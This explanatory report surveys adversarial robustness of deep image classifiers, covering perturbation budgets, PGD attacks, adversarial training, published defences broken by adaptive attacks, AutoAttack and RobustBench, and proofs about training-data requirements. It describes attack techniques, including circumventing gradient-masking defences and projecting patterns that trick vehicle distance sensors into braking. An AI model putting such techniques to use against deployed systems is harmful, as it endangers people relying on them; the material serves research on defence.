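# Adversarial robustness of deep learning classifiers and its dependence on training data

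## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, usually by a very small amount, so that a machine learning system gets them wrong. In the familiar case, a program labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixel values by less than the eye can notice, and the program gives the new picture a different label. Adversarial robustness is resistance to such changes. Battista Biggio and co-workers studied this as a security problem, for older kinds of classifier and for neural networks. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the field back to that work in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provable robustness. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.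 They produced one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

Whether a classifier withstands an attack depends on the attacker. It may also depend on whether the training data has wrong labels or has been tampered with, how much information the images contain about their labels, and which situations the images leave out.

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label y from a fixed list. For a picture, x is a long row of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, normally scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A deep learning classifier passes these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable parameters θ, often millions of them. To set the parameters, engineers collect a training set of many labelled inputs and choose a loss L(θ, x, y) that is small when the classifier favours the label y for x and large when it favours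 another. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training set. Engineers then use a separate test set, which plays no part in training, to measure how well the classifier works on new inputs.

Most of the research uses three public image datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at a much higher resolution.

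### The budget and the two accuracies

The definition of an adversarial example must limit how much an attacker can change the input. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. The altered input is x + δ, where x is the original input and δ is the change. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of δ, measured by a chosen norm.

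The size of an adversarial change is most often measured with the L-infinity or the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. A budget of 8/255 in this norm, the common choice for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker change every colour value at once by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale used in image files. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change one value by 0.5 or change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.009 each. An accuracy reported at ε = 0.5 can therefore be interpreted only if the norm is also given.

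Researchers use these norm limits for convenience, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that the limits match real threats poorly. Someone writing malware, for example, must keep the program working but need not keep the change small. Carlini and colleagues still defend the limits, arguing that a classifier that fails under a small norm limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, though passing is much weaker evidence that it would withstand them.

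Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change within the budget. In symbols, with P for the probability over pairs (x, y) from the source of the data:

standard accuracy = P[ f(x) = y ]

robust accuracy at ε = P[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals standard accuracy. An image counts as an error if any allowed δ causes a misclassification, so robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy or rise as the budget grows. A related measure, the attack success rate, is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack turns into errors.

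The words "for every δ" make robust accuracy hard to measure. Random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An exact check exists for common networks, but the problem is NP-complete, which in practice makes the check too slow for networks of any interesting size. Researchers instead estimate upper and lower bounds. For an upper bound, they run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. This figure is too high if a better attack exists, and weak attacks have repeatedly misled researchers. For a lower bound, they try to prove, for each test image, that no change within the budget can alter the classification. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and covered by such a proof is called certified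 robust accuracy.

Robustness is defined for a particular perturbation budget and does not depend on the attacker's skill, which affects only the estimate. Two classifiers' robustness can therefore be compared only at the same budget and in the same norm.

### A linear example

The reason that tiny changes can do so much is easiest to see in a linear classifier. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below:

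score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which is about 0.031. An attacker who wants a lower score reduces each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one, by the full 8/255. A single change of this kind moves the score by about 0.0003. But all 3,072 of them push the same way:

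3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A picture that began as a cat with a score of +0.5 is now a dog at −0.46. (The sum ignores the fact that pixel values cannot leave the range from 0 to 1.)

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change, with the same 8/255 every time. Most of the pushes cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size, the standard deviation, grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

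√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The altered image still shows a cat. The worst change affects the classifier's output about 55 times as much as a typical random change of the same size. In this case the ratio is √n, where n is the number of values in the image, so it grows as images get larger.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if each of a linear classifier's n inputs can change by up to ε, and its weights have average size m, its output can shift by at most ε × m × n. The change that causes the largest shift can be calculated without a search, so a linear classifier's robust accuracy can be computed exactly. When they applied this change to a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% at ε = 0.25.

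Deep networks are not linear, so applying the same arithmetic to them rests on the conjecture that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. Measurements are at least consistent with the gap this predicts between random and deliberate changes. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of pixel values, and the classifier still got 51% right, although a person could hardly read the digits. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the attacked network's accuracy to zero.

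### Finding the worst change, and training against it

For a deep network, the attacker has to search for a harmful change. The search uses the gradient of the loss, which shows the direction in which a small change to each input value raises the loss fastest. Training also uses a gradient, but it changes the parameters, whereas the attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image. The simplest attack takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which for a linear classifier is exactly the worst change described above.

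Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. It starts from a random point within the budget around the image, computes the gradient, moves every value a short distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has strayed outside the budget. Then it repeats:

next x = project( x + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x) )

Attackers often restart the search from several random points and keep the most damaging change they find, but this is not guaranteed to be the worst possible change.

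Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the same search into a method of training. Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low average loss. Adversarial training looks for parameters with a low average loss after the attacker has done his worst:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

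The attack solves the inner maximization, and training solves the outer minimization. In practice, the training algorithm perturbs each batch of images afresh with PGD, keeps the original labels, and updates the parameters on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way had 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% standard accuracy under ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

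Measured robustness also depends on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has none of this knowledge and can at most send inputs and read the answers, or build a substitute network and attack that, in the hope that the altered images also fool the original. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Comparisons between classifiers should use white-box figures, because black-box attacks can make a network look much more robust. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network got 50.0% right under a seven-step white-box attack. It got 64.2% right when the altered images came from a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images, when they came from a copy with ordinary training.

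### Useful, robust and non-robust features

So far the data have appeared only as raw material. The account that ties them most directly to adversarial examples comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They take a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks. They rescale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance 1. With E for the average over the data:

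- A feature f is useful if it correlates with the label: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.
- A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change: E[ minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.
- A useful feature is non-robust if its worst-case correlation falls below zero, so that the attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

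Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the label. If the budget allows an attacker to shift the feature's value by 0.1 in either direction, the worst-case correlation is 0.2 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 0.5, the worst-case correlation is −0.2 and the feature indicates the wrong label. The same feature can therefore be robust at a small budget and non-robust at a larger one. Faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels are easy to shift, for the reason given in the linear example.

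Ordinary training does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, since both lower the loss on unaltered images equally well. On this view, which Ilyas and colleagues tested experimentally, an adversarial example exploits a real pattern in the data that people don't notice, and training on a different dataset could remove the vulnerability.

The explanation based on predictive features may be incomplete, and those who proposed it do not claim otherwise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", errors that come from blind spots in one particular set of parameters and do not use any predictive feature of the data. If bugs made up most adversarial examples, changing the features in the data might do little to improve robustness. However, Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that a relatively large fraction of the images that fooled one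 network also fooled another whose training set had no images in common with the first, which would be odd if each network's errors were specific to that network.

### Four properties of the data, and a test

"The data" can mean the training set or the inputs a classifier receives in use, and the two are often confused. The official taxonomy from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), separates attacks at the deployment stage from attacks at the training stage. Evasion attacks, which produce adversarial examples, alter inputs after training has finished. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training stage, and data poisoning does so through the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training set and later adds the same pattern to an input. Robust accuracy concerns changes to inputs in use, and this report examines whether the training set makes those changes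 more or less effective.

Four properties of a training set might do so, and an experimenter can vary each of them.

Correctness is the share of training pairs in which the input accurately records what it is supposed to show and the label is right. The most common problem is label noise, meaning wrong labels from any cause. Researchers can test its effect by changing a known fraction of the labels and retraining the model.

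Trustworthiness concerns who could have altered the data and how much of it they could have altered. It depends on the dataset's history, which may leave no visible trace. Wrong labels don't prove tampering, since a careless annotator can mislabel 5% of a dataset that no attacker has touched. Correct labels don't rule it out either. NIST lists "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker has no control over the labels and changes only the images, so checking only the labels would miss the attack. Trustworthiness is tested by giving an attacker control over a stated share of the training data.

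Feature richness is the number of label-predicting properties in the inputs and the strength of each. In the notation above, it is the number of useful features and their values of ρ, though the values of γ at the chosen budget matter more for robustness. An experimenter can remove features from the images, weaken them or add new ones. A larger number of useful features does not necessarily increase robustness, because the extra ones may all be non-robust.

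Coverage is how fully the training set samples the situations and alterations that the classifier will encounter, such as different viewpoints, lighting, rare kinds of object, and deliberate changes. The number of images is only a rough measure of coverage, because ten photographs of the same cat in different light add some coverage but ten copies of one photograph add none. Although adversarial training covers more alterations, it counts as a training method because it adds no new source images.

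To test whether robustness depends on the training data as well as on the attack, researchers can hold the attack fixed, change only the data, and see whether robust accuracy changes. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, ran a version of this test by varying the amount of training data on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets, and they report that the amount was the main factor in robust performance.

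Holding the attack fixed means using the same procedure, norm, budget, number of steps and test images, but running the attack again on each classifier. Reusing altered images made against one classifier would make another look more robust than it is. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, the gap between 50.0% and 86.0% came entirely from which classifier the images were made against. The architecture and training method also have to stay the same, or the effects of changing them could be mistaken for effects of the data.

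Robust accuracy should be read alongside standard accuracy. Suppose one training set gives 90% standard and 50% robust accuracy, and a noisier one gives 80% and 45%. Robust accuracy is five points lower with the noisier set, but the attack success rate is about 44% in both cases. The noisier data made the classifier less accurate on unperturbed images, but attacks on the images it classifies correctly succeed about as often.

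A harder problem is that the properties of data seldom change one at a time. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023), a survey of 77 papers on how training data affect robustness to evasion attacks, found that most of the papers analyse a single property, although the properties are hard to change independently. For instance, reducing the number of input values per image should help robustness, but it also removes features that distinguish the classes. Such an experiment can pass the fixed-attack test, which establishes that the data matter, without showing which property was responsible.

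## Evidence from attacks on trained classifiers

The poor record of published defences is the best argument that the attacker matters more than the training data. Researchers have repeatedly presented a classifier as resistant to attack, and a more skilful attacker has then broken the same classifier without changing its training data or parameters. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker can often reduce a classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing, even when the classifier outperforms people on unaltered inputs.

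In these cases the classifier's robust accuracy never changed. It was low all along, and the early attacks, which could only bound it from above, failed to reveal it. With the lower bound from a proof added, the order is:

certified robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any one attack

The gap on the right consists of images for which a harmful change exists but the attacker did not find it. A weak attack widens this gap because it misses more of these changes.

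Occasionally the upper bound on robust accuracy from attacks almost meets the lower bound from a proof. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested an MNIST network trained to make its robustness provable. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the network's designers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein's stronger attack lowered this to 93.96%, and the proof guarantees at least 93.32%. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, that leaves 64 on which a better attack might still succeed. Few networks have such a tight proof. In 2020 provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets, so the evidence about the strongest CIFAR-10 networks came from attacks.

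### Defences that failed under better attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 whose developers had claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the classifier's design left the attacker without a usable gradient, although changes to the input that would cause misclassification still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

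Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the colour value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it to choose a perturbation. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues attacked the same classifier using a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47% accuracy in the same study, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack.

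In the designers' own tests, accuracy fell to 67% on altered images made against a different network, but only to 80% under a direct white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse must be a poor one. An attack is also suspicious if it still fails on some images when there is no limit on how much it can change them, since the attacker could then replace the picture altogether.

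Other defences used randomness to hide the gradient. One resized and padded each ImageNet picture at random before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on the images the network had originally classified correctly. They had considered an attack that accounted for many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and reduced the accuracy to zero.

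By 2020 nearly all designers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are built for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams replied and confirmed the results. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 figures from the two studies.

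| Defence | New attack by | L-infinity budget | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (cleans images with a generative model) | Athalye and colleagues | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
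| Error-correcting codes | Tramèr and colleagues | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Tramèr and colleagues | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

The ensemble-diversity defence, which trains several networks to disagree in their lower-ranked predictions, shows most clearly how much measured robustness depends on the attacker's skill. Its designers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues kept the network, test images and perturbation budget the same but tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. They then added a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image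 and works back towards the original. After a few repetitions, accuracy fell to zero.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they attacked, but this doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general, because they picked defences that illustrated different ideas and took only one where two rested on the same idea. A circumvented defence can also still have some accuracy under attack. Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it, ended at 43.9%, but the adversarially trained network it used had 42.5% without the blending, so nearly all the remaining robustness came from adversarial training.

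Adversarial training has held up much better. The published version of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 44.0% accuracy under Croce and Hein's much stronger attack, compared with 50.0% and 45.8% under the designers' own seven-step and twenty-step attacks. Two rounds of stronger attacks therefore lowered its accuracy by six percentage points, while the accuracy of several rival defenses fell to zero. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that robustness depends only on how hard someone has tried to break the model.

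### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A custom attack takes expert work, and two experts may not try equally hard. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run on any classifier with the same settings. They built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They begin with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the most damaging image found so far. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so a defence that only hides the gradient does not stop it.

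The two versions of PGD differ in the loss that they try to raise, and the reason is worth going through because it accounts for a good deal of false robustness. A network gives each class a score z and picks the class with the highest one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, first turns the scores into probabilities:

p(class i) = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(z) over all classes)

loss = −log p(correct class)

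If a network gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, that class has a probability of about 0.87 and the loss has a useful gradient. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the network's decisions, but it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that a computer rounds the loss and its gradient to zero. PGD then stops moving, so the network looks robust.

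Croce and Hein's alternative divides one difference between scores by another:

loss = −(correct score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, the new loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 gives −2,000/4,000, which is also −0.5, so rescaling no longer hides a network's vulnerability. Using the new loss can greatly reduce the accuracy measured on real networks. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.7% accuracy against the attack with cross-entropy loss but only 41.2% against the version with the new loss. Another network's accuracy dropped from 89.5% to zero with the same change.

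Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that had no random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than the designers had reported for 48 of the networks, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. For the remaining network, it was within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which came from an attack that needed far more computation. This was strong evidence that a fixed test could replace most of the evaluations published at the time.

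AutoAttack can't replace all custom attacks. Tramèr and colleagues tested four of the same defences as Croce and Hein, and AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two that the custom attacks broke completely. The k-winners-take-all defence, which switches off all but the strongest signals in each layer, kept 18.5% accuracy in Croce and Hein's test. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a version with a similar claimed accuracy to 0.16%. They also describe an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem, which holds that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops that attack but is still not robust. Any fixed test has this weakness, even if nobody exploits it on purpose. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

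*RobustBench* (2020) used the method to build a public leaderboard. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and it listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known robust accuracy. The two figures differ when another attack has lowered a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack did. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but criticises it for listing only robust models. Without ordinarily trained models for comparison, the leaderboard doesn't show how much standard accuracy each defence loses. *VanillaBench* adds these models and finds that the gap in standard accuracy has narrowed in recent models but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, the harder, 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10.

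Researchers still disagree about whether all this has made evaluation reliable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position*, an essay revised for a 2026 conference, that robustness to small changes remains largely unsolved after a decade and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. They are mainly concerned with language models, where they think the situation is worse. A test of a classifier can compare two labels and count the errors, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgement. Chatbot attackers also usually face no limit on how much they can change the input, and people still find more effective attacks than automated searches do.

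Rando and colleagues say that automated attacks on classifiers outperformed people, while Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The two claims are probably compatible, though they seem to conflict, and Carlini and Tramèr worked on both papers. A computer is far better than a person at searching for the worst change to the 3,072 numbers in a 32×32 colour image, but a person has to notice when the search is maximising the wrong quantity. A leaderboard's robustness figure from 2026 deserves more trust than a designer's own figure from 2018, but it is still an upper bound on the model's true robustness.

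### What the attacker can reach

The choice of perturbation budget can matter as much as the quality of the attack. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 classifier with 91% standard accuracy at two L-infinity budgets. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 48.0% at 4/255, which would count as moderate robustness, and to 9.9% at 8/255, which would count as hardly any.

Proofs of robustness also depend on the budget, since a certificate covers only changes within a stated limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an attack by Ghiasi and co-workers that exceeds the certified limit with changes that people still can't see. The certified classifier gives the wrong label and issues a certificate for it, although the proof remains correct within its limit.

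In practice the limit depends on how the attacker can reach the classifier's input. A website that accepts image files lets an attacker set every pixel exactly, as the standard attacks assume. If a camera feeds the classifier directly, the attacker has to change something in front of the lens, and distance, angle, light and focus all affect the pixel values the network receives. Whether the inputs can be trusted is therefore a separate question from whether the training data can be. A camera that digitally signs its pictures would expose any later tampering with the file, but a photograph of an altered road sign would pass the check because the file itself has not been changed.

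Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign is weaker than an attacker with pixel access in some ways and stronger in others. The sticker covers only part of the picture and has to work from many viewpoints. The attacker can allow for the viewpoints by averaging over them, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random resizing. But the change under the sticker can be as large as the ink permits. Take a sticker that covers 5% of a CIFAR-10-sized image and changes each colour value there by 0.5. It alters about 154 of the 3,072 values, and its L2 size is

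√154 × 0.5 ≈ 6.2

which is more than twelve times the common L2 budget of 0.5. The largest single change is about sixteen times the common L-infinity budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy at either budget therefore guarantees nothing against the sticker, and a classifier that fails at 8/255 may still read the sign correctly.

An attacker can also place a pattern in the scene. The most recent example concerns distance estimation, a different task from classification. In a press release, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes work on stereo cameras by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities. A stereo system judges distance from how far an object shifts between the pictures from two cameras placed side by side:

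distance = focal length × spacing of the cameras / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an object that shifts by 15 pixels between the two pictures is 20 metres away. To measure the shift, the system has to find the same point in both pictures, and on a repeating pattern many points look alike. If the pattern repeats every five pixels and the system matches a stripe to its neighbour, it may measure a shift of 20 pixels and put the object at 15 metres.

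Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimate the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a small, well-placed pattern could be enough. Attacks on several kinds of sensor at once are a harder problem. Rampazzi adds that the error can occur without an attacker, for instance in front of a striped fence. Her team chose to change how the systems handle repeated patterns because she thinks that more training examples would not remove the cause. This is a reason to look beyond the training data in stereo vision, but it is weak evidence about classifiers, which don't have to match points between two images.

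### Differences between models under the same attack

Skill and budget affect a measured accuracy in different ways:

accuracy under an attack = robust accuracy at ε + share of images on which the attack missed a harmful change

A stronger attack shrinks the last term but does not change the one before it. A larger perturbation budget can lower robust accuracy itself. Neither attack strength nor budget explains why some classifiers do better than others under the same attack at the same budget, and these differences are large. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from zero to 59.5%.

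The attacker-only view fails for at least one pair of MNIST networks, even if AutoAttack missed more harmful changes on some networks than on others, as it did with k-winners-take-all. At a budget of 0.3, the network with the proof has a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The network of Mądry and colleagues has at most 88.50%, because AutoAttack found errors on all the other test images. The true difference is therefore at least 4.8 percentage points, however good attackers become. Since both networks learned to read the same kind of digits, the difference probably comes from how their designers trained them, so a real difference in robustness need not come from a difference in data.

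On CIFAR-10 there is more reason to suspect that training data contributed to the difference in robustness. The network with 59.5% accuracy under attack was trained with additional data, which Croce and Hein single out as a step forward in robustness. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained without additional data, reached 44.0%. But the two networks came from different teams, which also made other training choices differently. Measuring how much of the 15-point gap the extra images account for would require training the same network in the same way with and without them.

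## Proofs about too few examples and wrong labels

A proof can establish how much extra training examples help without anyone training a network. It starts from a mathematical model that specifies exactly how inputs and labels arise, and can then cover every training method and the worst possible attack. Its weakness is that data from the model may not resemble photographs.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used two such models to study sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy. In both models, a single example can be enough for high standard accuracy, but robust accuracy can require many more, depending on the kind of data.

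### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

In the Gaussian model, a coin toss picks the label y, which is +1 or −1, and the input is

x = y · θ + σ · noise

Here θ is a fixed list of d numbers that is not given to the learning algorithm, and the noise is a list of d independent draws from the standard bell curve. Inputs of class +1 scatter around θ and inputs of class −1 around −θ. The entries of θ are typically about 1 in size, while σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). For example, with d = 10,000 and σ = 5, the noise in each entry is about five times as large as the signal.

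An algorithm that has seen one example x with label y can use w = y · x as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new input of class +1, the signal contributes about 10,000 to the score. The noise has random signs and mostly cancels, leaving a typical error of about 2,600, so the score has the wrong sign in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can lower this score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the linear example at the start. In that sum the noise does not cancel. The average absolute weight is about 4.1, although the signal in each weight is only about 1, so at ε = 0.25 the attacker can subtract

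0.25 × 10,000 × 4.1 ≈ 10,200

which is more than the typical score. The classifier now gets more than half of the inputs wrong.

A robust classifier exists for this task, but these weights don't produce it. If the weights were equal to θ, the typical score would still be 10,000, but the attacker could subtract only about 2,500. Averaging y · x over n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, which brings them closer to θ. With ten examples, the attacker can subtract about 3,800, and the classifier is almost always right again. To hold the noise in each weight at a fixed level, n must grow in proportion to σ², which in this model is proportional to √d.

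Schmidt and colleagues prove that the averaging classifier reaches 99% robust accuracy with about ε²√d examples, up to a constant factor, for budgets up to 1/4, though one example is enough at very small budgets. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any learned classifier, linear or not, has an expected robust error of almost 1/2, about the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer.

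In the proof of the lower bound, the attacker has the same n training examples as the learning algorithm and can calculate the best estimate of θ from them. Given these examples, new inputs of class +1 are distributed around this estimate, and new inputs of class −1 are distributed in the same way around its negative. When the examples are few and noisy, every entry of the estimate is close to zero. If no entry exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. Both distributions are then centred at zero and identical, so no classifier can tell the classes apart.

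This attacker makes one fixed change per class without looking at the classifier. The limit on robust accuracy therefore comes entirely from the shortage of training data, and reaching it doesn't require a more skilful attacker. The same change could arise without an attacker if the input distribution shifted by that amount after training.

The lower bound shows how the number of examples needed for robust learning grows with d, but it doesn't give a number for CIFAR-10. With σ at half of d^(1/4) and ε = 0.25, as in the example, it rules out robust learning from a single example only when an input has several million entries, far more than a CIFAR-10 image has. At four million entries, the bound implies a robust error of at least 45%. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may be less noisy than the data in their model, and that an algorithm with built-in knowledge of images might avoid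 the bound, which averages over all possible θ.

### Why the gap can close

In the Bernoulli model, every entry of an input is +1 or −1, like a black or white pixel. The two classes have fixed, opposite patterns, and each entry of an input agrees with its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. If d is again 10,000 and τ is 0.1, about 60% of the entries agree with the pattern. Two inputs then match in about 5,200 entries if they belong to the same class and about 4,800 if they don't, with a standard deviation of about 50. One labelled example is therefore enough to classify a new input by comparison.

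A linear classifier is still easy to attack, because on average an entry leans towards the pattern of its class by only 0.2. An attack with a budget above 0.2 therefore defeats even a linear classifier built from the exact pattern. At smaller budgets a linear classifier can be robust, but training it again requires a number of examples that grows roughly with √d.

A nonlinear classifier can first round each entry to +1 or −1, whichever is closer. If the attacker lowers an entry from +1 to 0.1, rounding restores it to +1. At any budget below 1, rounding recovers the original input exactly, so robust accuracy equals standard accuracy and one example is enough for both.

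Two kinds of data that are equally easy to classify can thus differ by a factor of about √d in the number of examples needed for robustness. The comparison also suggests why researchers made early progress on MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues built a rounding step into MNIST networks, they needed significantly fewer examples to make the networks robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values do not cluster at two extremes.

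### A rule that is hard to learn and a clue that gives it away

The gap between standard and robust accuracy can be much wider than √d. Prach and Lampert prove a "No Free Robustness" theorem. For any number of training examples n, they construct a family of two-class problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a classifier with 100% standard accuracy is easy to learn. Yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family.

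Each input has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 entries. The first d − 1 entries are each +1 or −1 at random, so they specify a corner of a (d − 1)-dimensional cube. A fixed rule assigns a label to every corner, and the family contains one problem for every possible rule. The last entry repeats the label as +t for one class and −t for the other, where t can be arbitrarily small.

An algorithm that uses only the sign of the last entry is right on every unaltered input. An attacker with a budget of t can set that entry to zero, and the classifier must then determine the label from the corner. Someone who knew the rule could do this robustly by rounding the large entries, as in the Bernoulli model. But a learning algorithm has labels only for the corners in its training set. Since the family contains every possible rule, those labels give no information about any other corner, and the algorithm can only guess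 there.

For n = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, log₂ n is about 15.6, so d = 16 + 7 = 23. The cube has 2²² = 4,194,304 corners, and 50,000 examples can cover at most 1.2% of them. Even if the algorithm makes no mistakes on the corners it has seen, its average error under attack is at least

1/2 × (1 − 50,000 / 4,194,304) ≈ 49.4%

More data helps, but slowly. An algorithm that memorises each corner would need about 16 million random examples to reach 99% robust accuracy, and each additional entry would double that number.

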